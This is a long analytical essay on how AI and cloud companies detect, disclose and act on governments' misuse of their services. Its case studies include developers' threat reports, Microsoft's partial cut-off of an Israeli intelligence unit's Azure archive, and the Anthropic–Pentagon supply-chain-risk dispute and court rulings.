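Commercial interest probably matters too, although the evidence is mixed. Anthropic doesn't officially offer Claude in Iran or China, so it has little revenue to lose by exposing users there. But it also attributed a covert influence operation, with high confidence, to United Arab Emirates officials. The user ran about 300 fake social media accounts and wrote testimony for supposedly independent witnesses to deliver at the UN. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had already bought shares in Anthropic. The Intercept (2026) described the stake as probably small, so this was a fairly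 weak test of the company's independence. Still, Anthropic could have avoided the embarrassment by not naming the Emirates.

The companies' political outlook may also influence where they look. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes disrupting "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" as part of the company's mission. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the company's October 2026 report concerned Russia and Iran. These governments do run such operations, but a team that searches mainly for them will seldom notice when a friendly democracy's interior ministry ranks its critics.

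### How much proof is enough?

EFF demands that Google and Amazon act on a credible risk without waiting for proof, partly because suppliers often can't see how their cloud and AI systems are used. It argues that a company that waits for a leaked document or a whistleblower will act only after the damage is done. This is a strong argument against requiring proof before a company acts if it has agreed not to monitor a client's use, because the proof may never arrive.

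The weakness of the credible-risk standard is that a developer that cannot see how a client uses its tools has to judge the client by its reputation. Police forces in many countries have bad human rights records, and almost any powerful AI tool could help them abuse someone. A developer that restricted every such client would cut off some that were using the tool only to translate witness statements.

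Developers' threat reports use standards of evidence between suspicion and proof. Anthropic states its confidence in some attributions. It had low confidence that a user recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and high confidence that two Iranian surveillance units were associated with paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Stating the uncertainty is more honest than leaving it out, but readers can't check the ratings without seeing the underlying conversations.

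OpenAI sometimes acts against accounts without naming who is behind them. In 2025 it banned Korean-language accounts that were trying to develop malware. Their activity overlapped with a security company's report on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions and was consistent with what experts know of North Korean hackers. OpenAI had enough evidence to close the accounts, but it said it couldn't independently attribute the activity to North Korea.

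The strictest standard requires a verified violation. Once the hypothetical developer had confirmed that the account belonged to the ministry, it could verify the breach of its terms in an afternoon, but verifying that an arrest followed could take years.

A hypothetical example shows how both a low and a high standard of proof can fail. Suppose a developer has 1,010 government accounts, ten of which are used to choose critics for arrest. Its automatic monitor flags nine of the ten, but it also flags 5% of the other thousand, or 50 accounts, so only about 15% of the 59 flagged accounts are involved in this misuse. If the developer denounced every government on the list, it would make 50 false accusations. If it waited for proof of an actual arrest and found it in three cases, it would accuse nobody falsely, but the other seven governments could continue the misuse.

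The developer can avoid much of this trouble by requiring more proof for harsher measures. A flag is enough reason for an employee to read the requests, if the contract allows it. The content of the requests is enough reason to block the rankings. To name the ministry, the developer needs to be sure who was using the account.

### The privacy cost of looking harder

Closer monitoring would catch more misuse, but it would also let the developer's staff read more of what other clients do in private. Logs that contain a ministry's arrest list may also contain a hospital's patient notes or a lawyer's advice to a client. Thieves can steal the logs, courts can demand them, and the developer's own government may want them to find out what foreign governments are asking.

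A ministry has a weaker claim to privacy than a citizen, which is a reason to monitor government accounts more closely than private ones. But a ministry's files also contain citizens' private information. If its requests include a list of people it wants to arrest, a developer that keeps those requests as evidence creates a second copy of the list. The developer should restrict who can open that copy and delete the names when it no longer needs them.

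### Why outsiders often know first

In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories published an investigation of S2T, an apparently Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, based partly on a company brochure it found among leaked files from the Colombian military. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account, which it linked to S2T, that was using Claude to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The activity closely matched the brochure. Anthropic's monitoring allowed it to intervene while the system was still in its pilot stage, which the journalists couldn't do, but they had already publicly described the kind of activity to look for.

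Outsiders often learn about abuse before the developer does because they see its effects. Victims know that the police have questioned them or seized their phones, and local human rights groups can compare victims' accounts. A developer's sales and support staff may hear how a client wants to use the product long before any monitor flags a request. The Global Network Initiative recommends that companies use press reports, employees' concerns and complaints from civil society to learn how clients use their services.

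People targeted by the police seldom know whether the police used a model, or which company made it. A petitioner knows that officers came to the door, but not that a model had put the petitioner's name fifth on a list. The petitioner's lawyer may notice that the police arrested people in a strange order, but only the developer could match that order to a ranking. If the lawyer asks after the 30-day logs have expired, the developer may no longer have the records to do so.

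## Did publicity force the change? Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft learned from a newspaper that an Israeli intelligence unit was apparently storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. Within two months Microsoft had investigated, cut the unit off from some services and announced that it had done so. Because journalists had already exposed the surveillance, the case is better evidence of how a supplier reacts to publicity than of what happens when a supplier is the first to disclose misuse.

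### A broad allegation and a precise one

Earlier in 2025 the Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. The military could then check the results against its own AI targeting systems. According to Fortune, Microsoft employees were also raising concerns, and the company began an internal review with help from an outside firm.

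Microsoft (2025) announced in May that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. They had also found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The company admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with Microsoft software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

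On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more precise allegation. They reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank in a separate area of Azure since 2022. GeekWire reported that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a data centre in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the journalists that the unit had used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza. According to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud to store 'a million calls'* (2025), the military had also used the recordings to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them after the fact.

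In its May review, Microsoft mainly examined whether its technology had hurt anyone, while the August report alleged that one unit was storing one kind of data in one place. The August allegation was easier to check and required no proof of harm, because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians even if no one uses the recordings to pick targets. Microsoft's later findings therefore don't prove that its May statement about harm was false, but they badly undermine the assurance that the ministry was complying with the terms. Microsoft did not address harm again in either of its later reports on the inquiry.

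On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling and promised to publish the factual findings. Protests at its headquarters near Seattle became more confrontational during the review. Police arrested 20 people there on 20 August, and a week later protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft fired four employees over the protests, citing serious breaches of company policy, according to The Jerusalem Post.

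### What the investigators looked at

On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the defence ministry. The investigators had read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened anything the ministry stored. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report. This evidence included information about how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

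Usage records can show that a customer is running something large, and roughly where, but not whose voices are on the recordings. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Saying that Microsoft "could not" look inside the archive is slightly generous, since Microsoft made those commitments itself. They are still worth keeping, because without them Microsoft's investigators might have listened to the same private calls that the unit had recorded. But they also mean that Microsoft will probably never be able to confirm what the archive contained.

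But Microsoft acted on evidence from its own records. The unit had reportedly been using the storage since 2022, so many of those records must have existed when the first review ended in May. Apparently the first reviewers had no reason to examine one unit's storage in one country, and the journalists later gave Microsoft one.

The reviewers may also not have received candid answers. Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems, according to a Globes report summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). The Guardian reported that the inquiry also considered whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between the company and the military. Some employees may have had little choice, because a foreign government can forbid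 people who hold its security clearance to tell head office what a client is doing. An AI developer with a sales team in the invented ministry's capital could have the same problem if the team were unable or unwilling to mention the arrest lists.

### What Microsoft told the public

Smith's notice was closer to a disclosure than a denunciation. It named the ministry but not the unit, which the press identified, and it did not explicitly say that the ministry had broken the rules. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, that it had found supporting evidence, and that it was acting to ensure compliance with its terms. *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek, went further, reporting that the review "had determined" that the ministry's unit was using Microsoft's products to help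 carry out mass surveillance.

Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, came out on 4 June 2026, according to *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). The summary adds little about the facts. Covington had finished its work, and its findings "remain the same".

| Question | What Microsoft has said | What it has not said |
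|---|---|---|
| Who was the client? | A unit within Israel's defence ministry | Which unit |
| What was the evidence? | Information on storage in the Netherlands and on the use of AI services | Amounts, dates and the text of Covington's report |
| What did it cut off? | "Specified" subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI | Which ones |
| What did the client reply? | The ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms | Whether it tried to, and how |
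| Who inside the company knew? | Staff will get clearer guidance, and Microsoft will review how it oversees security clearances | Any finding about its employees in Israel |

Some of these omissions are reasonable. The unit's identity was already widely known, and exact storage figures might reveal something about an intelligence agency's capacity. It matters more that Microsoft has not identified the services it disabled. Its June summary still lists AI services "including language translation" among those it provides to the ministry, and translation is one of the uses the Associated Press described. Microsoft may have stopped the unit from translating intercepted calls while letting other departments translate paperwork, but outsiders cannot check this.

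In August 2025 Microsoft had promised to share the factual findings of the review "once it is complete". Microsoft can say that the summary does this, but the summary told readers almost nothing about Covington's findings that Smith hadn't told them in September 2025.

### The head of Microsoft Israel

Microsoft said even less about its own managers. In early May 2026 it announced that Alon Haimovich, who had run the Israeli subsidiary for four years, would be "stepping down" at the end of the month, and it praised the subsidiary's growth during his tenure, according to The National (2026). But Globes, the Israeli business newspaper that broke the story, reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that he left after global management had investigated the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, amid concern that it had violated the company's code of ethics. Several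 managers responsible for governance reportedly left too, and Microsoft placed the subsidiary under its French branch.

Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes Haimovich's departure directly to the findings of a quiet review by a team from abroad. Microsoft has not confirmed this, and its June summary doesn't mention Haimovich. In August the company appointed Nati Amsterdam, who had led Nvidia's Israeli business for a decade, to succeed Haimovich, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026).

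EFF welcomed the departure as a sign that executives can lose their jobs for breaking a company's human rights commitments, but objected that the public shouldn't have to "infer the connection". If Haimovich misled headquarters, other country managers would benefit from knowing that this was why he left. If he didn't, Microsoft's silence may be unfair to him, because he had to leave under press reports that the company neither confirms nor corrects.

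### What happened to the recordings

The cut-off probably protected few of the people in the archive. GeekWire, citing the Guardian, reports that Unit 8200 seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. People familiar with the transfer said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about this. If the timing is right, the unit was moving its archive at about the time Microsoft announced its review, and the services Microsoft disabled in late September held much less data than before.

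A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that losing the services had not harmed military operations, and other Israeli officials made the same claim. The newspaper added that the military had its own means of intercepting communications long before it used Microsoft's technology.

An American criminal case against Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023, has since complicated that claim. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, collected 50 recordings of calls made that day on two phone lines belonging to him and gave six to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative states in the court filings that Israeli authorities have been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the cloud services holding them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt authentication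 of the six copies. As of mid-October 2026 nobody had reported a ruling, and the originals may still exist.

So either the backups were less complete than the officials said, or they didn't cover the Shin Bet's files. The case also shows a drawback of cutting off an archive, one that campaigners seldom discuss. Recordings that a state gathered by spying on a whole population can include evidence about a massacre, and a court may need the originals. A supplier could keep a sealed copy that only a judge can open, but it would then also be holding everybody else's calls.

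Microsoft has not said whether it asked the ministry to delete anything. Its June summary only mentions press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor. For most of the people recorded, the main change may be that a different company stores their calls.

### Five changes to procedure

In June, Microsoft also announced changes to its procedures. It is strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, and reviewing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. It will periodically re-examine its acceptable use policies, for example when a war begins or a project grows. Employees will get more guidance on what the rules mean in practice, and they can now report concerns, anonymously if they like, through a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

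The changes address the apparent failure fairly well. If employees in Israel knew what the unit was doing and headquarters didn't, a reporting channel and clearer rules on clearances might alert headquarters to the next case sooner. But none of the five changes commits Microsoft to telling the public about such a case. The company also gives outsiders no test for judging whether the new checks work. And a stricter review before signing doesn't affect contracts it has already signed.

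### Did publicity achieve what the internal review had not?

The sequence of events suggests that publicity forced the change. Microsoft looked in the spring and found nothing, then looked again after the Guardian's article and found enough to act within seven weeks. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign founded by former employees, claimed that only its sustained pressure had made the decision possible. EFF credits workers, journalists, campaigners and the wider public.

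Publicity both embarrassed Microsoft and showed the company where to look, and the two effects are hard to separate. Embarrassment alone had not been enough to force a change in the spring, when Microsoft already faced protests and critical press reports. This is some evidence that the detail about where to look mattered more, although the protests also grew much more disruptive in August.

A third possibility is that Microsoft was worried about legal risk, which a company can respond to without feeling any shame. The servers were in the European Union, and Globes reported that the military's possible breaches of Microsoft's terms could expose the company to legal and regulatory risk there. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties later filed a data protection complaint in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters, accusing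 the company of facilitating war crimes and obscuring evidence of illegal data processing.

Whatever the mechanism, the publicity changed what Microsoft did. There is no sign that it changed what Israel did, and state behavior is what research on naming and shaming tries to measure. A developer that can read its client's requests, like the one in the invented case, probably doesn't need press coverage, because it already has the detail that Microsoft lacked in May, though it may not face the same embarrassment.

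### Did a measured approach keep the relationship?

Microsoft's conduct can also look like a sensible mix of public and private steps. It told the ministry of its decision, discussed it with officials and gave them a chance to reply. It disabled only some services, and in the same notice Smith stressed that Microsoft would keep protecting Israel against cyberattacks. Ynet's *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* found it unlikely that the company would have risked its relationship with Israel without some warning.

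The relationship survived. JNS reports that the ministry is expected to seek renewal of key Microsoft contracts at the end of 2026, though probably on a smaller scale. The Decoder, again relying on Globes, adds that defence units have already moved large parts of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, which would leave Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. Losing that business hurts Microsoft, but much less than a formal blacklisting would.

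However, giving the client time harmed other people. An Israeli security official called Microsoft's decision unilateral but said preparations for it had been under way for weeks. The unit hardly needed a private warning, because it had learned what was coming from the newspaper article and the August announcement. If Microsoft had frozen the storage on 6 August, it might have stopped the transfer, but it would have been acting against a military at war based on one article, before checking anything.

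### Did Microsoft do too little?

Human rights groups mostly called the cut-off a good first step. *Israel/Palestine* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) describes a letter that Human Rights Watch and five other organisations sent to Microsoft the day after Smith's notice. They asked the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities, suspend anything that contributed to abuses, and end the relationship where it found such a contribution. The groups also tried private engagement first, but only for two weeks, and published the letter before Microsoft's promised reply was due.

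Human Rights Watch argues that years of reports about Israeli surveillance gave Microsoft ample reason to investigate more closely much earlier. No Azure for Apartheid wants Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military and government.

Ending all of Microsoft's Israeli contracts would go well beyond what its evidence supports, and would also end protection against cyberattacks that could hit hospitals and power stations. The demand for a wider review is harder to reject. Microsoft limited its second inquiry to the allegation a newspaper had printed and used a method that can't reveal what clients store, so it has little basis for assuring anyone that its other Israeli contracts are free of misuse.

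Outside groups have continued to make new allegations. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care, pray or visit family. Citing technical logs from a whistleblower, they say Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands handle the app's core monitoring and security functions, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli 'apartheid' via military permit app*. Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed the records.

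The same day, on the eve of Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting, a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent the company a second warning letter. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services Likely Contributing Substantially to Israeli* (2026) reports that the groups accused Microsoft of contributing to atrocity crimes in Gaza and demanded the full report of factual findings that they say it promised.

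### Should a company have this power over a state?

Other critics thought Microsoft had done too much. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* warned that losing the ability to store civilians' calls could harm Israel's national security, because the recordings let the military hear people planning attacks. Bet Levi (2025), in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*, saw a broader problem in the military's dependence on American technology companies.

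The Israeli side can't easily claim both that the cut-off endangered the country and that it did no damage to operations. The unit's failure to foresee the attack of 7 October, even though the archive had reportedly been running since 2022, also weakens the security argument. The recordings may still have prevented smaller attacks that the public has never heard about.

Smith answered the objection by saying that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to sell. This is partly fair, since Microsoft refused only to store the calls. But Berger recounts that sources told the Guardian Unit 8200 had turned to Microsoft because its own computers could not "bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls". If that is true, only a few companies can provide storage on this scale, and together they could have stopped the programme.

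Acting alone, Microsoft could only send the unit to a competitor. It was free to suspend the service partly because it had lost the bidding for Project Nimbus, the government cloud contract that reportedly bars Google and Amazon from cutting Israel off. The defence units have been moving their work to those two companies. Other security agencies may learn from this and insist on similar terms before they buy, and the next supplier to discover an archive like this one may then have no right to suspend service.

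## Does raising concerns privately prevent retaliation? Anthropic and the US Department of War

Nobody has established that the US Department of War (the Pentagon) misused Claude. Anthropic didn't accuse it of breaking the existing terms, and had no direct way to tell whether it had. The two sides fought over what a new contract would allow. The case is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a developer that finds misuse and reports it, but better evidence of the consequences of milder steps, such as asking a powerful client how it uses a model and insisting on limits.

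The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, even though Anthropic had not cut off service to any client. Microsoft kept most of its relationship with a military client after cutting off part of that client's service.

### A question about the Maduro raid

Officials said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude was used in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior defence official told Albergotti that Palantir had taken the conversation as disapproval. Anthropic denied raising any concern about the raid and described the conversation as routine.

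The government's account in court is vaguer. In a declaration, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who was negotiating with Anthropic, mentioned a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that supplied the department with operational support software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which reviewed the declaration in August, named neither Palantir nor the raid in its ruling, though the description fits both. The accounts also differ on who spoke. Albergotti's source described an employee, while Michael referred to "Anthropic leadership" in an earlier memorandum.

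Some facts are undisputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the government punished the company that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in that operation. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and he wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" it. Even by the government's account, someone at Anthropic asked about a permitted use, and the company took no further action.

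In its denial, Anthropic concedes that a conversation took place. The dispute is about what the Anthropic employee meant by it, which is hard to judge from a second-hand account.

### Three months of emails

The contract dispute is much better documented. In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

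From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael argued about this by email and traded draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. In January he told Michael that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and was not second-guessing how the department conducts operations. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

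This was a fair attempt at private persuasion. The emails were specific and polite, and went to an official with the power to change the terms. But neither side kept the wider dispute private. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, publicly ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. News reports quoted him saying that the department wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on democracies' abuse of AI, and gave the New York Times an interview on the subject in February. Both men complained in their emails about the "noise". The case therefore can't show how the Pentagon would have treated a company that objected only in private.

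### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide it without the limits.

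Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department demanded.

President Trump responded the next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also expected Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months while it found a replacement. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which is why two courts became involved.

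The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What officials held against the company

Two days before that email, Michael had written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that an ordinary business negotiation had turned into an "unacceptable national security threat" by stages:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the department more than the law did.
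2. It asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
3. It used the talks for its own public relations and became increasingly hostile in the press.
4. Its leadership questioned the use of its technology during active military operations.

The last item is the reported conversation with Palantir. Officials treated the question raised there as a sign of hostility, even though asking a question is the mildest response a developer can make.

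The second item also began in private. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for control. His reading has some basis, because an officer who needed an exception during a battle would have to call the company and wait for an answer.

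Keeping criticism inside the company did not protect Anthropic either. On 27 February Amodei sent employees a memo that called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater". A news site published the memo within a week, and the government cited it in court, even though officials had apparently not seen it when they made the designation.

Michael wrote his reasons after Hegseth had publicly announced the result, so they are good evidence of what officials were prepared to use against a supplier but weaker evidence of what provoked them. A developer deciding whether to ask a question has reason to worry about both.

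### California: punishment for public criticism

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled on 27 August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects.

She relied partly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had repeatedly cited its public statements as a reason to distrust it. She also relied on timing, since she found no official mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement.

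The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin didn't accept this. The same two limits had applied for two years, while the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. The private talks had stayed respectful, and the department kept negotiating after the designation. She concluded that officials objected to the public pressure more than to the contractual position.

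She gave the reported question about the operation little weight. The government hadn't explained why one question, with no action afterwards, led it to fear that Anthropic would poison its own models. In her view, asking probing questions or being stubborn about a contract doesn't make a supplier a potential adversary.

By then the government mainly argued that Anthropic's behaviour made it hard to trust and that it might secretly alter a future version of Claude. Its lawyers had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin held that the law Hegseth had used concerns covert sabotage by an adversary. If officials could use it against any company they found too difficult to trust, it would have no meaningful limits.

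She also found procedural faults. The government gave Anthropic no chance to answer the charges beforehand, though a short reply could have corrected the mistake about disabling Claude. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the department's under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure was available but didn't discuss any.

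Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude. She objected to the much wider punishment, including Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for that ban.

### Washington: punishment for refusing a term

Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. That law's wording is more favourable to the government because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, whereas the law in the California case refers to "an adversary".

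In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial control over how the department obtains AI during a war.

At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and described an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set aside both the officials' rhetoric and the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off, but he thought the model's unpredictability would still be a concern. Every model the Pentagon might buy instead is also unpredictable.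 Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that unpredictability and distrust of the supplier might together be enough to justify the label.

The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's supply chain risk designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas begins his account with Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. The designation stemmed from that refusal, not from the company's speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). If so, neither the press statements nor the question about the raid caused it.

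The majority in Washington held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains. The two courts disagreed about how much a judge should require as support for such a risk. Lin wanted a specific reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its product, while the majority deferred much more to Hegseth's judgement.

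Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, dissented. She disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the wider bans that Lin struck down have no effect.

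### The government's case

The officials' main argument, though angrily worded, is serious. A military can't plan around a tool if the supplier may object to how it is used. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, commanders answer to the president, whom voters choose, and to Congress, which makes the law, while Amodei is unelected.

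Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes its case more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

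The two limits could be hard to apply under pressure, even if they look narrow, because officers and lawyers can disagree about when a weapon counts as autonomous or how much data collection makes surveillance "mass". A company that keeps two limits this year may also ask for a third next year, when the military depends on it more heavily. Swingle's warning about new red lines was reasonable, even though Anthropic had been giving up limits during the talks.

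Even if the Pentagon declines to buy from Anthropic, it can still end up depending on Claude, because companies like Palantir build it into their products. The government told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers didn't adequately address this problem. She replied that Michael hadn't mentioned it in his memorandum and that the ordinary rules seem to cover subcontractors.

These arguments justify switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier. They may also justify keeping Claude out of weapons systems that other companies build, but they don't justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude in its payroll department or making the housing finance agency give it up. The designation that survived in Washington is narrower and more defensible than the rest of what the government did.

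Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon also said it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic ruled out. If that is right, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was about who decides which uses are allowed. Anthropic could answer that the government may become interested in those uses later, and that a lawful-use clause would then offer no protection where the law is out of date.

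### Would silence have helped?

The courts' findings on why the government acted against Anthropic lead to nearly opposite advice. If Lin is right that publicity prompted the measures beyond the loss of the contract, Anthropic might have avoided them by refusing quietly. If the appeals court is right that the refusal alone was enough to prompt them, keeping quiet would not have helped.

Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for the appeals court's view. He threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he tied the threat to the clause. A company that signed by the deadline would presumably have avoided the designation. Lin answered that signing wouldn't have removed the supposed risk, because the government claimed to fear hidden changes to the model whatever the contract said. But government lawyers made that claim months afterwards, so it is weak evidence of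 what Hegseth would have done in February.

However, Amodei's essay, his interview and weeks of press coverage all came before the ultimatum. The refusal also doesn't easily explain the scale of the response. A department that only needed different terms could have let the contract lapse. Instead, the president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and banned its products at agencies with no military role. Most plausibly, the refusal put the company at risk of exclusion, and the publicity made the punishment much broader.

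That reading gives some support to confidential engagement. On their own, the private emails seem to have done Anthropic little harm, and they were still leading to new drafts after the designation. But they didn't secure the concession either, and two things said in private ended up in Michael's memorandum. For the ICRC, confidentiality is an understanding that both parties have a reason to keep. Anthropic had no such understanding with the Pentagon, so private talks restrained it without giving it much protection.

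The alleged question to Palantir wasn't confidential engagement in the strict sense, because it went to another supplier rather than to the client. Palantir depends on the Pentagon for business, so it had an obvious reason to pass the conversation on. A direct question to the department might have caused less suspicion, though Michael might have objected to that too. Developers that can't see how a client uses their systems have the greatest need to ask, but the developer in the invented case can read the ministry's requests and doesn't have to take the risk of asking.

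### What public criticism gained and lost

Anthropic's public stance brought it a lot of support, but the government won in the appeals court. Outsiders filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

Lin's ruling gave public criticism legal protection under the American constitution, so a developer that denounced a foreign ministry might not get similar protection from that country's courts. Anthropic was also arguing about policy and its own contract, whereas a developer that revealed how a client had used its model on a classified network would face secrecy laws that played no part in Lin's decision.

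Court protection also takes time. The bans were in force for almost a month before Lin suspended them on 26 March. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about staying associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin noted that the growth came after she had stopped the measures. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to benefit from the ruling.

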